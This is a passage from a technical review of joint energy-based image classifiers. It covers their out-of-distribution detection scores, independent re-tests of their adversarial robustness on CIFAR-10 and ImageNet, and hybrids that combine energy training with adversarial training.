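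The gradient score has the best worst-case result on the six tests. It never falls below 0.75, whereas the ordinary classifier falls to 0.62 on CelebA. This is arguably the original JEM's strongest OOD result, although it has no error bars and the proposed explanation is doubtful.

### What the density responds to

The generated images showed that the JEM assigns higher density to cars and white backgrounds. Grathwohl and colleagues also found that log-densities cluster around a different average for each class. A single threshold would therefore reject more images from low-density classes, even if all the images were equally typical of their class. It would also be more likely to reject an animal in a forest than a car on a white background, though both appear in the training data.

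The density score also varies between training runs. In Knopov's two SGLD runs, the density's AUROC against SVHN was 0.568 and 0.608 at the last stable checkpoints, compared with 0.67 in the original experiments. In the first run, the AUROC went from 0.424 at epoch 45 to 0.558, 0.418 and then 0.568 at epoch 105, while accuracy stayed between 89.9% and 92.9%. Values below 0.5 appeared long before training failed, so collapse alone does not explain the inverted energies. A user who chose a checkpoint by accuracy could easily get a detector that ranks house numbers as more familiar than photographs.

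Even at that run's best checkpoint, the average energies were −0.259 for CIFAR-10 and −0.205 for SVHN, a difference of 0.054, which corresponds to a density ratio of only about 1.06. This fits the earlier calculation that a sampler with too little noise can leave the energy far too flat.

### The energy of an ordinary classifier

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) applied the marginal energy to classifiers trained only with cross-entropy. The detector flags an input if this energy is too high. It needs no retraining, sampling or additional data.

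The false positive rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of confidence lowered this rate from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets, including SVHN. Energy therefore mainly helps when almost every familiar image must pass.

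They also set their results beside the published AUROCs for the JEM.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The first and third rows use the same formula, but the network that wasn't trained to model a density does better on all three datasets. The JEM's advantage on CelebA also disappears, since its confidence result is only 0.01 higher than the ordinary classifier's energy result. The comparison leaves out the JEM's gradient score and the tests on noise and grey images, and the ordinary network differs from Grathwohl and colleagues' baseline. The results still suggest that SGLD training is not necessary for good OOD detection.

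### Why it can work without a learned density

Cross-entropy leaves the common shift in the logits undetermined, so it is surprising that the energy of an ordinary classifier is informative at all. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. A short calculation shows when this is true. If one small gradient step of size η changes the logits of a training image directly, its marginal energy changes by

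η · (Σ_j p(j|x)² − p(y|x))

where y is the correct class. The sum of squares cannot exceed the largest class probability, so the energy cannot rise if the correct class is already on top. For the earlier input with class probabilities 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, the change is about −0.023η.

The mean logit does not change in this step, so the energy falls only because the class probabilities become more sharply peaked.

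Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two images. The network's confidence is 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on an SVHN image, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. An energy gap of that size can come from the difference in confidence alone. With ten classes, a mean logit of zero and the remaining probability spread evenly, the negative energy is 6.1 at a confidence of 0.99 and 10.3 at 0.9999. Detection also depends only on how the images are ranked, and confidence already ranks these two correctly.

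Energy can do better only where it ranks images differently. Its relation to confidence is

−E(x) = (largest logit) − log(confidence)

so energy also takes into account how high the largest logit is. Suppose one image has logits 10, 8 and 0, and another has 4, 0 and 0. The first has a confidence of 0.88 and a negative energy of 10.1, and the second has 0.96 and 4.0. Confidence ranks the second image as more familiar, while energy ranks the first. If high logits mean that the network has found strong evidence for a class, the first image might be an animal that looks like both a cat and a dog, and the second something with only faint traces of any class. Energy would then be the better score.

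That pattern is plausible for networks whose features respond strongly to the kinds of objects they were trained on, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The claim that the energy is "provably aligned" with the density of inputs is therefore true only of the density that the logits define. Srinivas and Fleuret's test with noisy images showed that this density need not resemble that of real images.

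Training can also tie down the shift directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a large collection of other photographs, with a penalty on familiar images whose energy is above one limit and on the other photographs whose energy is below another:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

This reduced the average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, and the AUROC reached 0.99 on SVHN, 0.94 on CIFAR-100 and 1.00 on CelebA. JEM training also raises the energy of images outside the training set, but the model generates those images itself, and they come to resemble the training data. This method uses photographs of other things instead, so it needs a suitable collection of outliers, and its results depend on how closely those outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs met in use.

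### Energy-based models against other density models

In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) asked whether EBMs detect unfamiliar inputs better than normalizing flows, the family of exact density models that includes Glow. They trained EBMs on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, using SGLD, VERA's generator or score matching.

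EBMs trained with SGLD had an average detection score 11.9% higher than flows. Those trained with VERA scored 4.3% higher, and those trained with score matching 4.3% lower. The paper concludes that EBMs have no consistent advantage. All three methods beat the energy of an ordinary classifier by 36% to 63%, but much of this gap comes from tabular data and artificial inputs. On one tabular dataset, the SGLD model scored 98.2 and the classifier's energy scored 33.4.

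The CIFAR-10 results below show average precision in percent. If there are equally many familiar and unfamiliar images, chance gives about 50.

| Model and score | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 62.8 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 39.2 |
| Glow, density | 58.3 | 74.7 | 63.0 | 31.6 | 50.2 |
| SGLD without labels | 50.5 | 43.9 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 76.2 |
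| SGLD with cross-entropy (a JEM) | 49.8 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| VERA without labels | 56.0 | 74.0 | 67.4 | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| VERA with cross-entropy | 61.4 | 85.0 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| SGLD on a classifier's features | 77.9 | 66.2 | 80.6 | 97.4 | 98.6 |

The JEM trained with SGLD is close to chance on all five datasets. It differs too much from the original model to count as a replication, since the network had only 10 layers, the training images had much more noise added, and each update used 100 SGLD steps after runs with 20 consistently diverged. VERA with cross-entropy does well on faces but poorly on house numbers (SVHN) and textures, so replacing the sampler did not solve the problem. The ordinary classifier's energy also does much worse on SVHN than in Liu and colleagues' tests. Their larger network and different training may explain the difference, but one would also expect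 it because the loss does not constrain shifts in the energy.

Grathwohl and colleagues suggested that the JEM outperformed Du and Mordatch's EBM because it used labels. In Elflein and colleagues' experiments, adding the cross-entropy term improved detection of unfamiliar natural inputs by about 30% on average. The gains were large on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, but on CIFAR-10 the term made detection worse with SGLD and slightly worse with VERA.

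The researchers made noise images of varying smoothness. An energy-based model (EBM) trained without labels gave smoother images a higher density, much as Glow gives plain images a higher density. The density of an EBM trained with labels hardly depended on smoothness.

The same cross-entropy term made artificial inputs harder to detect, by about 12% on average. With a higher weight on cross-entropy, the density grew exponentially as inputs moved further from the data. This happens because the logits are used as log-densities, so the density is their exponential, and far from the data a typical network's logits grow roughly in proportion to the size of the input. In one test, the researchers left the pixel values of SVHN images between 0 and 255 instead of rescaling them. The ordinary classifier's energy scored 30.7, the lowest possible value for two equally large groups, so it ranked all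 of these images as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image. A simple range check would catch such inputs, but the example shows that low energy can be a poor sign of familiarity outside the region covered by training.

The best results in the table come from training the classifier and the density model separately. Elflein and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, then fitted an EBM to its internal features. On natural images, this improved detection by 54% on average over EBMs trained on pixels. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also fits an energy to a pretrained classifier's features, and reports results that match or beat those of strong feature-based detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both approaches learn a density without training the classifier as a JEM, so the classifier's accuracy and calibration don't change.

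### Larger benchmarks

d'Hondt and colleagues list OOD detection among the reported benefits of both the original JEM and SADA-JEM, and note that nearly all evaluations of JEMs have used images. Most of these images are also very small. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, compares nearly 40 methods on the full thousand classes of ImageNet. It also includes what it calls full-spectrum detection, in which a detector has to accept known classes under changed conditions and still flag new classes. A density that depends on the background could do badly here, because it might reject a familiar object in an unusual setting.

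Some evidence suggests that energies can work as OOD scores at this scale. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) compares the energy of a large image generator with the prediction errors of diffusion models, and finds that the energy is the better score. The generator was trained with the help of features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, but these probably don't explain its lead, because a diffusion model trained with the same features scored about the same as one without them. Since the generator is not a classifier, these results don't show that a classifier's logits can supply a good energy score.

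## Adversarial robustness and its re-tests

The original JEM resists adversarial attacks better than an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy can fall to zero under such attacks. However, stronger attacks removed most of the robustness that Grathwohl and colleagues had reported, and showed that the JEM is far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies how much an attacker may change an image and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Most tests on CIFAR-10 scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and let the attacker either change each value by up to 8/255 (an L∞ limit) or make a change to the whole image with a Euclidean (L2) norm of up to 0.5.

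Robust accuracies under the L∞ limit of 8/255 and the L2 limit of 0.5 are not interchangeable, because the two limits allow different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An L2 change of 0.5 alters each value by only about 2.3 levels if spread evenly over the image, but an attacker could also alter a single value by about 128 levels if the whole change is concentrated there.

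In most of the tests, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The standard attack, PGD, repeats the step

x_next = P(x + η · d)

where d is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the step size, and P moves the result back to the nearest image within the limit. PGD can miss an adversarial example that a better search would find. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true one.

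### Undoing an attack by sampling

Grathwohl and colleagues argued that an attacked image can be close to a real one in pixel values and still lie in a region of low density, where the classifier has seen few examples. A few SGLD steps should move the attacked image to a nearby point of higher density, which might undo the attack. They called the model JEM-0 when it classifies an image directly, and JEM-1 or JEM-10 when it first refines the image with one or ten steps.

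The formula for the step shows how this could fail. Apart from the noise, refinement moves the image along

−∇_x E(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) · ∇_x f(x)[y]

This is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the model's current class probabilities. Suppose an attack changes an image's logits from 5, 1 and 0 to 5, 6 and 0. The wrong class now has a probability of 0.73, so its logit's gradient gets most of the weight, and refinement may strengthen the mistake. The attack has also lowered the marginal energy from −5.02 to −6.32, so the attacked image has about 3.6 times the density of the original under the model.

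The cross-entropy loss equals E(x,y) − E(x), so an attacker can increase it by raising the joint energy or lowering the marginal energy. Yin and colleagues cite an analysis in which attacks did both. Refinement can help only where the attacked image has a lower density than nearby images of the correct class.

### The 2020 evaluation

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the same 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images on every model, because the attacks took a lot of computation. They ran PGD for 40 steps from each of 20 random starting points and used a binary search to look for the smallest change that fooled the model. When refinement was on, the attacker could compute gradients through the sampling steps. The sampler's noise makes each run slightly different, so they averaged the log-probabilities over five runs and attacked the average. With one refinement step, averaging over ten runs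 instead of five made little difference.

JEM-0 was noticeably more robust than the ordinary classifier under both norms, and refinement made it more robust still. The JEM was less robust than the adversarially trained classifiers at many attack sizes, but the same JEM resisted attacks under both norms, whereas each adversarially trained classifier had been trained against the norm used to attack it.

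The researchers also checked whether the sampling steps were hiding useful gradients from the attacker. PGD beat two attacks that don't use gradients, so they concluded that its gradients were usable. They also created adversarial examples for JEM-0 and tested them on JEM-1 and JEM-10. Most no longer fooled the model after refinement.

A final experiment started from noise and changed it until the model was more than 90% confident that the image showed a car. The ordinary classifier reached that confidence on images that still looked like unstructured noise, while the JEM's images developed recognisable parts of cars. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that a JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images. As a general claim, this conflicts with their own OOD tests, where the JEM was usually more confident about uniform noise than about real photographs.

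### AutoAttack on the original model

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 published models, including the JEM. Its method, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and continue from the best point found so far. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

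Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0, then reused the same adversarial examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10. They used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and L∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

| Refinement steps | Clean accuracy | 4/255: reported in 2020 | 4/255: AutoAttack | 8/255: reported in 2020 | 8/255: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.55% | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.49% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
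| 10 | 91.0% | 72.6% | 47.97% | 47.6% | 9.92% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, JEM-10 had appeared slightly more robust than a standard adversarially trained classifier, with 47.6% accuracy against a reported 47.04%. AutoAttack reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 44.04% and JEM-10's to 9.92%. Under AutoAttack, the ten refinement steps improved accuracy by only 3.6 points, down from 27.8, and they lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.8 points. Even 9.92% may be too high, because the adversarial examples were designed for JEM-0 without accounting for refinement.

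The results at 4/255 held up better. JEM-0 kept 42.55% of the 50.8% first reported, so it does have substantial robustness to smaller changes.

### Why the first attacks overestimated robustness

Croce and Hein identify two common weaknesses of PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image is

(p(y|x) − 1) · ∇_x f(x)[y] + Σ_j≠y p(j|x) · ∇_x f(x)[j]

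If the network is almost certain of the correct class y, every factor in front of a gradient is close to zero. The computer may then round the whole result to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. AutoAttack therefore also uses a loss based on ratios of logits. For a correctly classified image, this loss is

−(largest logit − second largest) / (largest logit − third largest)

For logits 5, 1 and 0, the ratio is −0.8, and doubling the logits doesn't change it. On one of the defences tested, robust accuracy was 79.67% when the improved PGD attack used cross-entropy as its loss and 41.16% when it used this ratio.

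Overconfidence doesn't explain the JEM's results, though, because cross-entropy was the more effective loss against JEM-0, leaving 7.19% robust accuracy compared with 12.63% for the ratio. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) also reports 9.29% robust accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack for a JEM with the same clean accuracy, probably the same released network. An ordinary PGD attack can therefore find most of the adversarial examples that the 2020 evaluation missed. The original attack's settings are a more likely cause than its basic method, since Croce and Hein found that PGD depends heavily on its step size. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 300 images, the standard error of the reported 19.8% is about 2.3 points, and AutoAttack's result is 13.4 points lower.

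The gradient-free attacks were too weak a check. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack left JEM-0 with 73.12% robust accuracy, ten times what the best gradient-based attack left. A gradient-based attack can easily beat a gradient-free one and still miss many adversarial examples.

The binary search may explain why refinement did so well in the original transfer test. It looks for the smallest successful change, so its adversarial examples barely cross the boundary between classes, and a slight movement can bring them back. Croce and Hein consider FAB unsuitable for randomised defences for the same reason. When their other attacks used the full allowance of 8/255, ten refinement steps corrected few of the mistakes.

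### Robustness without a density

Under the L2 limit, the main independent test is by Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They ran AutoAttack on a pretrained JEM without refinement and compared it with several networks of their own. Some of these learned from a large collection of other photographs in addition to CIFAR-10:

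- Outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes equal probability on those other photographs.
- ACET does the same, but first uses gradients to search around each photograph for a nearby image on which the network does worst.

Neither method models a density or attacks the CIFAR-10 images during training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% |
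| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% |
| Original JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% |

The JEM reaches more than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training without seeing any adversarial examples of its training images. This is an advantage over ordinary training, but ACET achieves higher robust accuracy without a density. Comparing outlier exposure with ACET points to gradient-based search as a likely cause of the robustness. Their objectives are the same apart from this search, and robust accuracy is 0.0% without it and 52.3% with it. The ACET network was smaller, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a smaller network is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

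The JEM's robustness could likewise come from the gradient-based search in SGLD training rather than from learning the density. To test this, one could train a network on the samples from a JEM's chains but replace the energy term with a penalty on confident predictions. If this network were as robust as the JEM, robustness would not require the density objective.

Augustin and colleagues also attacked OOD detection. They altered unfamiliar images, by at most 1.0 in L2 norm, to make the network confident about them. The average AUROC of the JEM's confidence fell from 0.750 to 0.146, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 0.889 to 0.574. ACET, which trains against this kind of attack, still scored 0.819 under attack. A JEM's confidence is therefore a poor safeguard against someone who deliberately disguises unfamiliar inputs.

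They also measured calibration, using temperature scaling before computing the ECE. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier had an ECE of 1.0% and the JEM had 3.9%. The networks differ, and it is unclear whether the team applied temperature scaling to the pretrained JEM or only to the networks they trained themselves. Still, the ordinary classifier's low ECE makes it doubtful that a JEM is the better way to get calibrated predictions on CIFAR-10.

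### JEM++ and SADA-JEM

Later comparisons include JEM++, which limits the sampler's steps, and SADA-JEM, which also smooths the training of the weights. Jiang and colleagues ran attacks under the L∞ limit, and Yin and colleagues list results under the L2 limit. PGD-20 is PGD run for 20 steps.

| Model | L∞ 8/255: PGD-20 | L∞ 8/255: AutoAttack | L2 0.5: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | 7.28% | 4.28% | 40.5% |
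| JEM++ | – | 41.06% | – |
| SADA-JEM | 43.64% | 29.63% | 31.93% |
| Standard adversarial training | 55.08% | – | 75.73% |

Jiang and colleagues used the standard attacks without adjusting them for particular defences. They presumably did not use refinement, since their 4.28% for the original JEM is close to Croce and Hein's 6.36% without it. The 40.5% matches Augustin and colleagues' result for a JEM without refinement, so Yin and colleagues probably took it from there. The 75.73% is for a larger adversarially trained network from the same team's published code. The table credits each model only to the paper that introduced it, so who measured SADA-JEM's 31.93% is less clear.

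SADA-JEM's accuracy is 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, which means AutoAttack fools it on about a third of the images that survived PGD-20. For nine adversarial training methods that Jiang and colleagues tested in the same way, the drop was typically about 5 points and never more than 8.3. SADA-JEM's gradients may be less useful to a simple attack, so that PGD gets stuck before it finds an adversarial example, or 20 steps may be too few for this network. Running PGD for several hundred steps from many starting points would help to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, PGD-20 overstates SADA-JEM's robustness, and an attack designed for the model might reduce its accuracy below the 29.63% measured under AutoAttack.

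JEM++'s accuracy of 41.06% is surprisingly high. It is nearly ten times the original JEM's figure and close to the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for standard adversarial training, although JEM++ does not train on adversarial examples. Its sampler limits how far an image can move in each step, much as PGD does, which might help. But the figure comes from a single paper, and it could also be high because misleading gradients weakened the attack. It needs an independent test with attacks designed for JEM++.

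SADA-JEM looks much more robust than the original JEM against L∞-bounded attacks but less robust against L2-bounded ones. This could reflect a real difference between the two kinds of attack, or the two papers may have evaluated different SADA-JEM networks, as their different accuracies and FIDs suggest. An L2 test of the network that Jiang and colleagues used would show which explanation is right.

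### Do better generative models resist attacks better?

The results don't show that models that generate better images are usually harder to fool, as they should be if robustness came from learning what real images look like.

Du and Mordatch's EBM and the original JEM generate images of similar quality, with FIDs of 37.9 and 38.4. Hill and colleagues attacked both under the L∞ limit of 8/255 and measured a higher robust accuracy for Du and Mordatch's model (32.2%) than for the JEM (9.3%), even though Du and Mordatch's model classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

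In Yin and colleagues' comparison, SADA-JEM has a better FID than the original JEM, 9.41 against 38.4, but its robust accuracy under the L2 limit is 8.6 points lower. Standard adversarial training has a worse FID than SADA-JEM, 28.41, but more than twice the robust accuracy. SADA-JEM also has a better FID than JEM++ but is less robust under the L∞ limit. The original JEM has the worst FID of the three and is the least robust under that limit.

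EGC, which learns its energy by removing noise, is a larger-scale counterexample. The results below are for ImageNet with an L2 limit of 3.0. A change of this size, spread evenly over an image, alters each pixel value by less than two brightness levels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGC | 78.90% | 13.56% | 6.05 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
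| Adversarial training, WRN-50-4 | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |

EGC generates the best images of the three models and is by far the least robust to adversarial attacks. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the larger is more robust but has a worse FID.

The comparisons show that a low FID doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't prove that better generation reduces it, because these models also differ in size, architecture and the way they generate images. One reason a model can have a low FID without being robust is that FID depends on the images the sampler produces, often after a long path from noise, while robust accuracy depends on how quickly the logits change very close to a real image. The sampler can produce convincing images even if small changes to those images still alter the predicted class.

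FID is also a poor measure of the density itself, so a model with an accurate density might still be robust. But an accurate density would not guarantee robustness, because a flexible network can learn p(x) without changing its class probabilities.

### Defence by long sampling runs

Hill and colleagues used an EBM to clean images before classification. They trained the EBM without labels and trained an ordinary classifier separately. To classify an image, they ran 1,500 Langevin steps on it with the EBM and passed the result to the classifier.

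Unlike the original JEM's sampler, theirs used the correct ratio of noise to gradient step. They also trained the EBM so that long chains would keep producing realistic images. They began training with Adam, which quickly produced good images from short chains, and then switched to plain gradient descent, which gradually made the images from long chains realistic too.

The defence relies on a chain removing the attacker's small changes before it changes what the image shows. A fully converged chain no longer depends on its starting point, so it would lose the image's class too. In practice, chains often stay near one kind of image for a long time. Hill and colleagues found almost no protection with up to 100 steps, and the gains levelled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computation.

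The first test of the defence used adversarial examples generated without accounting for its sampling, with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Each table cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then on attacked ones.

| Model | No sampling | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate EBM and classifier | 95.3%, 0.0% | 95.9%, 0.0% | 84.1%, 78.9% |
| Du and Mordatch's EBM | 47.1%, 32.2% | 48.9%, 36.7% | 48.7%, 37.5% |
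| Original JEM | 92.8%, 9.3% | 90.9%, 12.6% | 75.5%, 23.8% |

Grathwohl and colleagues expected more refinement steps to make the JEM more robust, but lacked the resources to run the attacks. With 1,500 steps, robust accuracy rises to only 23.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images falls by 17 points. Hill and colleagues attribute this to unstable long chains. When they trained their own EBM with Adam throughout, its long chains also produced oversaturated images that the classifier could not label reliably.

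They then designed an attack on their own defence. It runs the full sampling procedure, computes the loss gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient, averaged over 15 chains per step, to the original image. This attack reduced robust accuracy from 78.9% to 54.9%. That is higher than the 45.8% they list for standard adversarial training, but lower than the 62.5% for a version that uses additional unlabelled images.

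This robustness takes a lot of computation. Individual chains can lead to different predictions, so Hill and colleagues average the logits over 150 chains, which takes 225,000 Langevin steps per image. A single attack on the whole test set took about two and a half days on four GPUs. The attack uses an approximate gradient, because it treats the cleaned image as the original and ignores how the 1,500 steps transform a small change. A more accurate gradient might lower the 54.9%.

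Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a range of defences that do extra optimisation when they classify an image. They found that none was significantly more robust than defences that leave the trained network and its inputs unchanged, and that some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and recommend testing each such defence with attacks adapted to it.

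## Combining joint energy training with adversarial training

JEM training and adversarial training both use gradients to search for inputs, so several groups have combined them since 2021, hoping to get the robustness of adversarial training along with the accuracy and generated images of a JEM. The most robust of these hybrids, EB-JDAT, reportedly keeps 66.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, though its ablation suggests that the energy terms contribute little to this accuracy.

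Earlier results suggested that the two kinds of training overlap. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that adversarially trained classifiers can generate convincing images, fill in missing parts of images and turn an object of one class into another. Each task involves refining an image step by step, much as SGLD does, although the classifiers are trained without a density objective.

### What an attack does to the energies

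Since the cross-entropy loss equals E(x,y) − E(x), a PGD attack moves an image in a direction based on

∇_x E(x,y) − ∇_x E(x)

An adversarial attack raises the joint energy of the image with its correct label and lowers the image's marginal energy. SGLD also lowers the marginal energy, but it adds noise and ignores the label.

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, measured joint and marginal energies on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Untargeted PGD greatly lowered the marginal energy of CIFAR-10 images. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, raised it, because they reduce the loss for that class and so reverse the sign of the marginal-energy term. Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between logits, hardly changed it. Marginal energy is therefore an unreliable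 way to detect adversarial images.

### Adversarial training as approximate density training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, started from the gradient used to train a joint density. It raises the correct logit on a real image x and lowers the logit of a generated image x̃ for a label ŷ drawn from the network's own predictions. They added and subtracted one term to split this gradient in two:

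[∇f(x)[y] − ∇f(x̃)[y]] + [∇f(x̃)[y] − ∇f(x̃)[ŷ]]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The second bracket, averaged over ŷ, equals ∇ log p(y|x̃), which is the adversarial training update if x̃ is an attacked image. If x̃ is a real image with label y, the first bracket disappears and what remains is the ordinary cross-entropy update. On this account, the three kinds of training differ mainly in which images they use as samples from the model.

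The correspondence is loose, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge by calling adversarial training a biased form of maximum likelihood. A true sample from the model would have no connection to x, so training the network to give it x's label would make no sense. Adversarial training can use x's label for x̃ because x̃ is a slightly altered copy of x.

The researchers also used the first bracket to design a penalty equal to the squared difference between the correct-class logits of the real and attacked images. With a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.6% to 57.0%, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same (86.6% compared with 86.8%). This is weak support for the density account, because following the likelihood gradient would raise the real image's logit and lower the attacked image's, whereas the penalty pulls them together. The evaluation also didn't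 include AutoAttack.

With a sampler based on this analysis, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 generated images with an Inception Score of 9.80, better than the original JEM's 8.76, but an FID of 55.91, much worse than the JEM's 38.4. Wang and colleagues say the images have a realistic overall structure but visible flaws in the details.

### JEAT: attacked images in a JEM's loss

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, tracked the joint and marginal energies during adversarial training. Attacks raised the joint energy and weight updates lowered it again, which left a flat, low-energy region around the real images. The researchers argue that a robust classifier can generate images because of this region. The updates had no consistent effect on the marginal energy, which is expected because adding the same constant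 to every logit changes the marginal energy but not the loss.

Training with random noise instead of adversarial attacks had a similar effect. Classifiers trained on images with noise of strength 24/255 could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, but at 8/255 the objects were hard to recognise. The paper describes random noise as a blind attack that sometimes raises the energy by chance.

Their method, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), creates x̃ with a single attack step that raises the joint energy. It also generates a sample x̂ with SGLD, then minimises

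cross-entropy(x̃, y) + E(x̃) − E(x̂)

This is the JEM loss with the attacked image in place of the real one. Writing the cross-entropy as E(x̃,y) − E(x̃) simplifies it to

E(x̃,y) − E(x̂)

JEAT therefore lowers the joint energy of attacked images and raises the marginal energy of samples.

On CIFAR-10, JEAT had 30.55% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 6.11% for the original JEM, but its clean accuracy was lower (85.16% against 92.90%). Their FIDs were nearly the same (38.24 and 38.40). The abstract claims state-of-the-art robustness, but the robustness table compares JEAT only with other hybrid models. Standard adversarial training had 55.08% accuracy under PGD-20 in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so JEAT loses nearly 8 points of the JEM's clean accuracy and reaches little more than half of that robustness. The single attack step may partly explain the lower robustness.

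Zhu and colleagues also report a score-matching measure on which lower values are meant to indicate a better density. JEAT scores 0.023, the JEM 0.330 and an adversarially trained classifier 2.83. The measure averages half the squared gradient of the energy minus the sum of its second derivatives. A constant energy scores 0, which is better than all three models, and a model with the right gradients would score below 0. JEAT's low score may therefore reflect a flat energy more than an accurate one.

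In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) reported that their combination of joint energy training and adversarial training trained more stably than a JEM and improved the Inception Score and FID on CIFAR-10.

### TRADES and WEAT

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training that classifies clean images and adds a penalty for giving attacked copies different class probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Mirza and colleagues rewrote it in terms of energies:

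average over classes k of [E(x̃,k) − E(x,k)] + E(x) − E(x̃)

The average weights each class by its probability for the clean image. The researchers studied this because of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training. In standard adversarial training, robust overfitting began when the marginal energies of clean and attacked training images diverged. With TRADES, the difference between these energies stayed almost constant, and the researchers concluded that TRADES reduces overfitting by aligning them.

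The formula alone doesn't require the marginal energies to align, because adding the same constant to all the logits of the attacked image leaves the loss unchanged. TRADES can therefore keep these energies close only through the shared weights and the course of training. Showing that the energy difference causes overfitting would require controlling that difference directly. Mirza does this with a regularizer in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* and reports that it reduces robust overfitting on several benchmarks.

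WEAT, a method from Mirza and colleagues, weights each training image according to its marginal energy. It is closer to ordinary adversarial training than to a JEM because it doesn't train on samples generated by the model. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy is 83.36% on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack.

### EB-JDAT: a joint model of clean and attacked images

EB-JDAT stands for Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training. Jiang and colleagues built it on JEM++ and SADA-JEM, using a WideResNet-28-10. They start from a joint density over a clean image x, its attacked copy x̃ and the label y:

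p(x, x̃, y) = p(x) · p(x̃|x) · p(y|x̃,x)

Each factor contributes one gradient term to the weight update:

- **p(x):** the usual JEM term, which lowers the energy of real images and raises that of SGLD samples.
- **p(x̃|x):** a term meant to bring the energies of clean and attacked images together.
- **p(y|x̃,x):** a cross-entropy term, as in adversarial training.

The middle factor is new. To train it, the researchers start near a real image and take five steps uphill in joint energy, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The search is SGLD in reverse, without noise. The weight update should then reduce the energy difference they found:

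minimise over the weights: the average of max [E(x̃) − E(x)]

The original image is one of the candidates in the search for the maximum, so a perfect search would never make this difference negative. The JEM's own energy difference has no such lower limit, which may be one reason the new term stabilises training.

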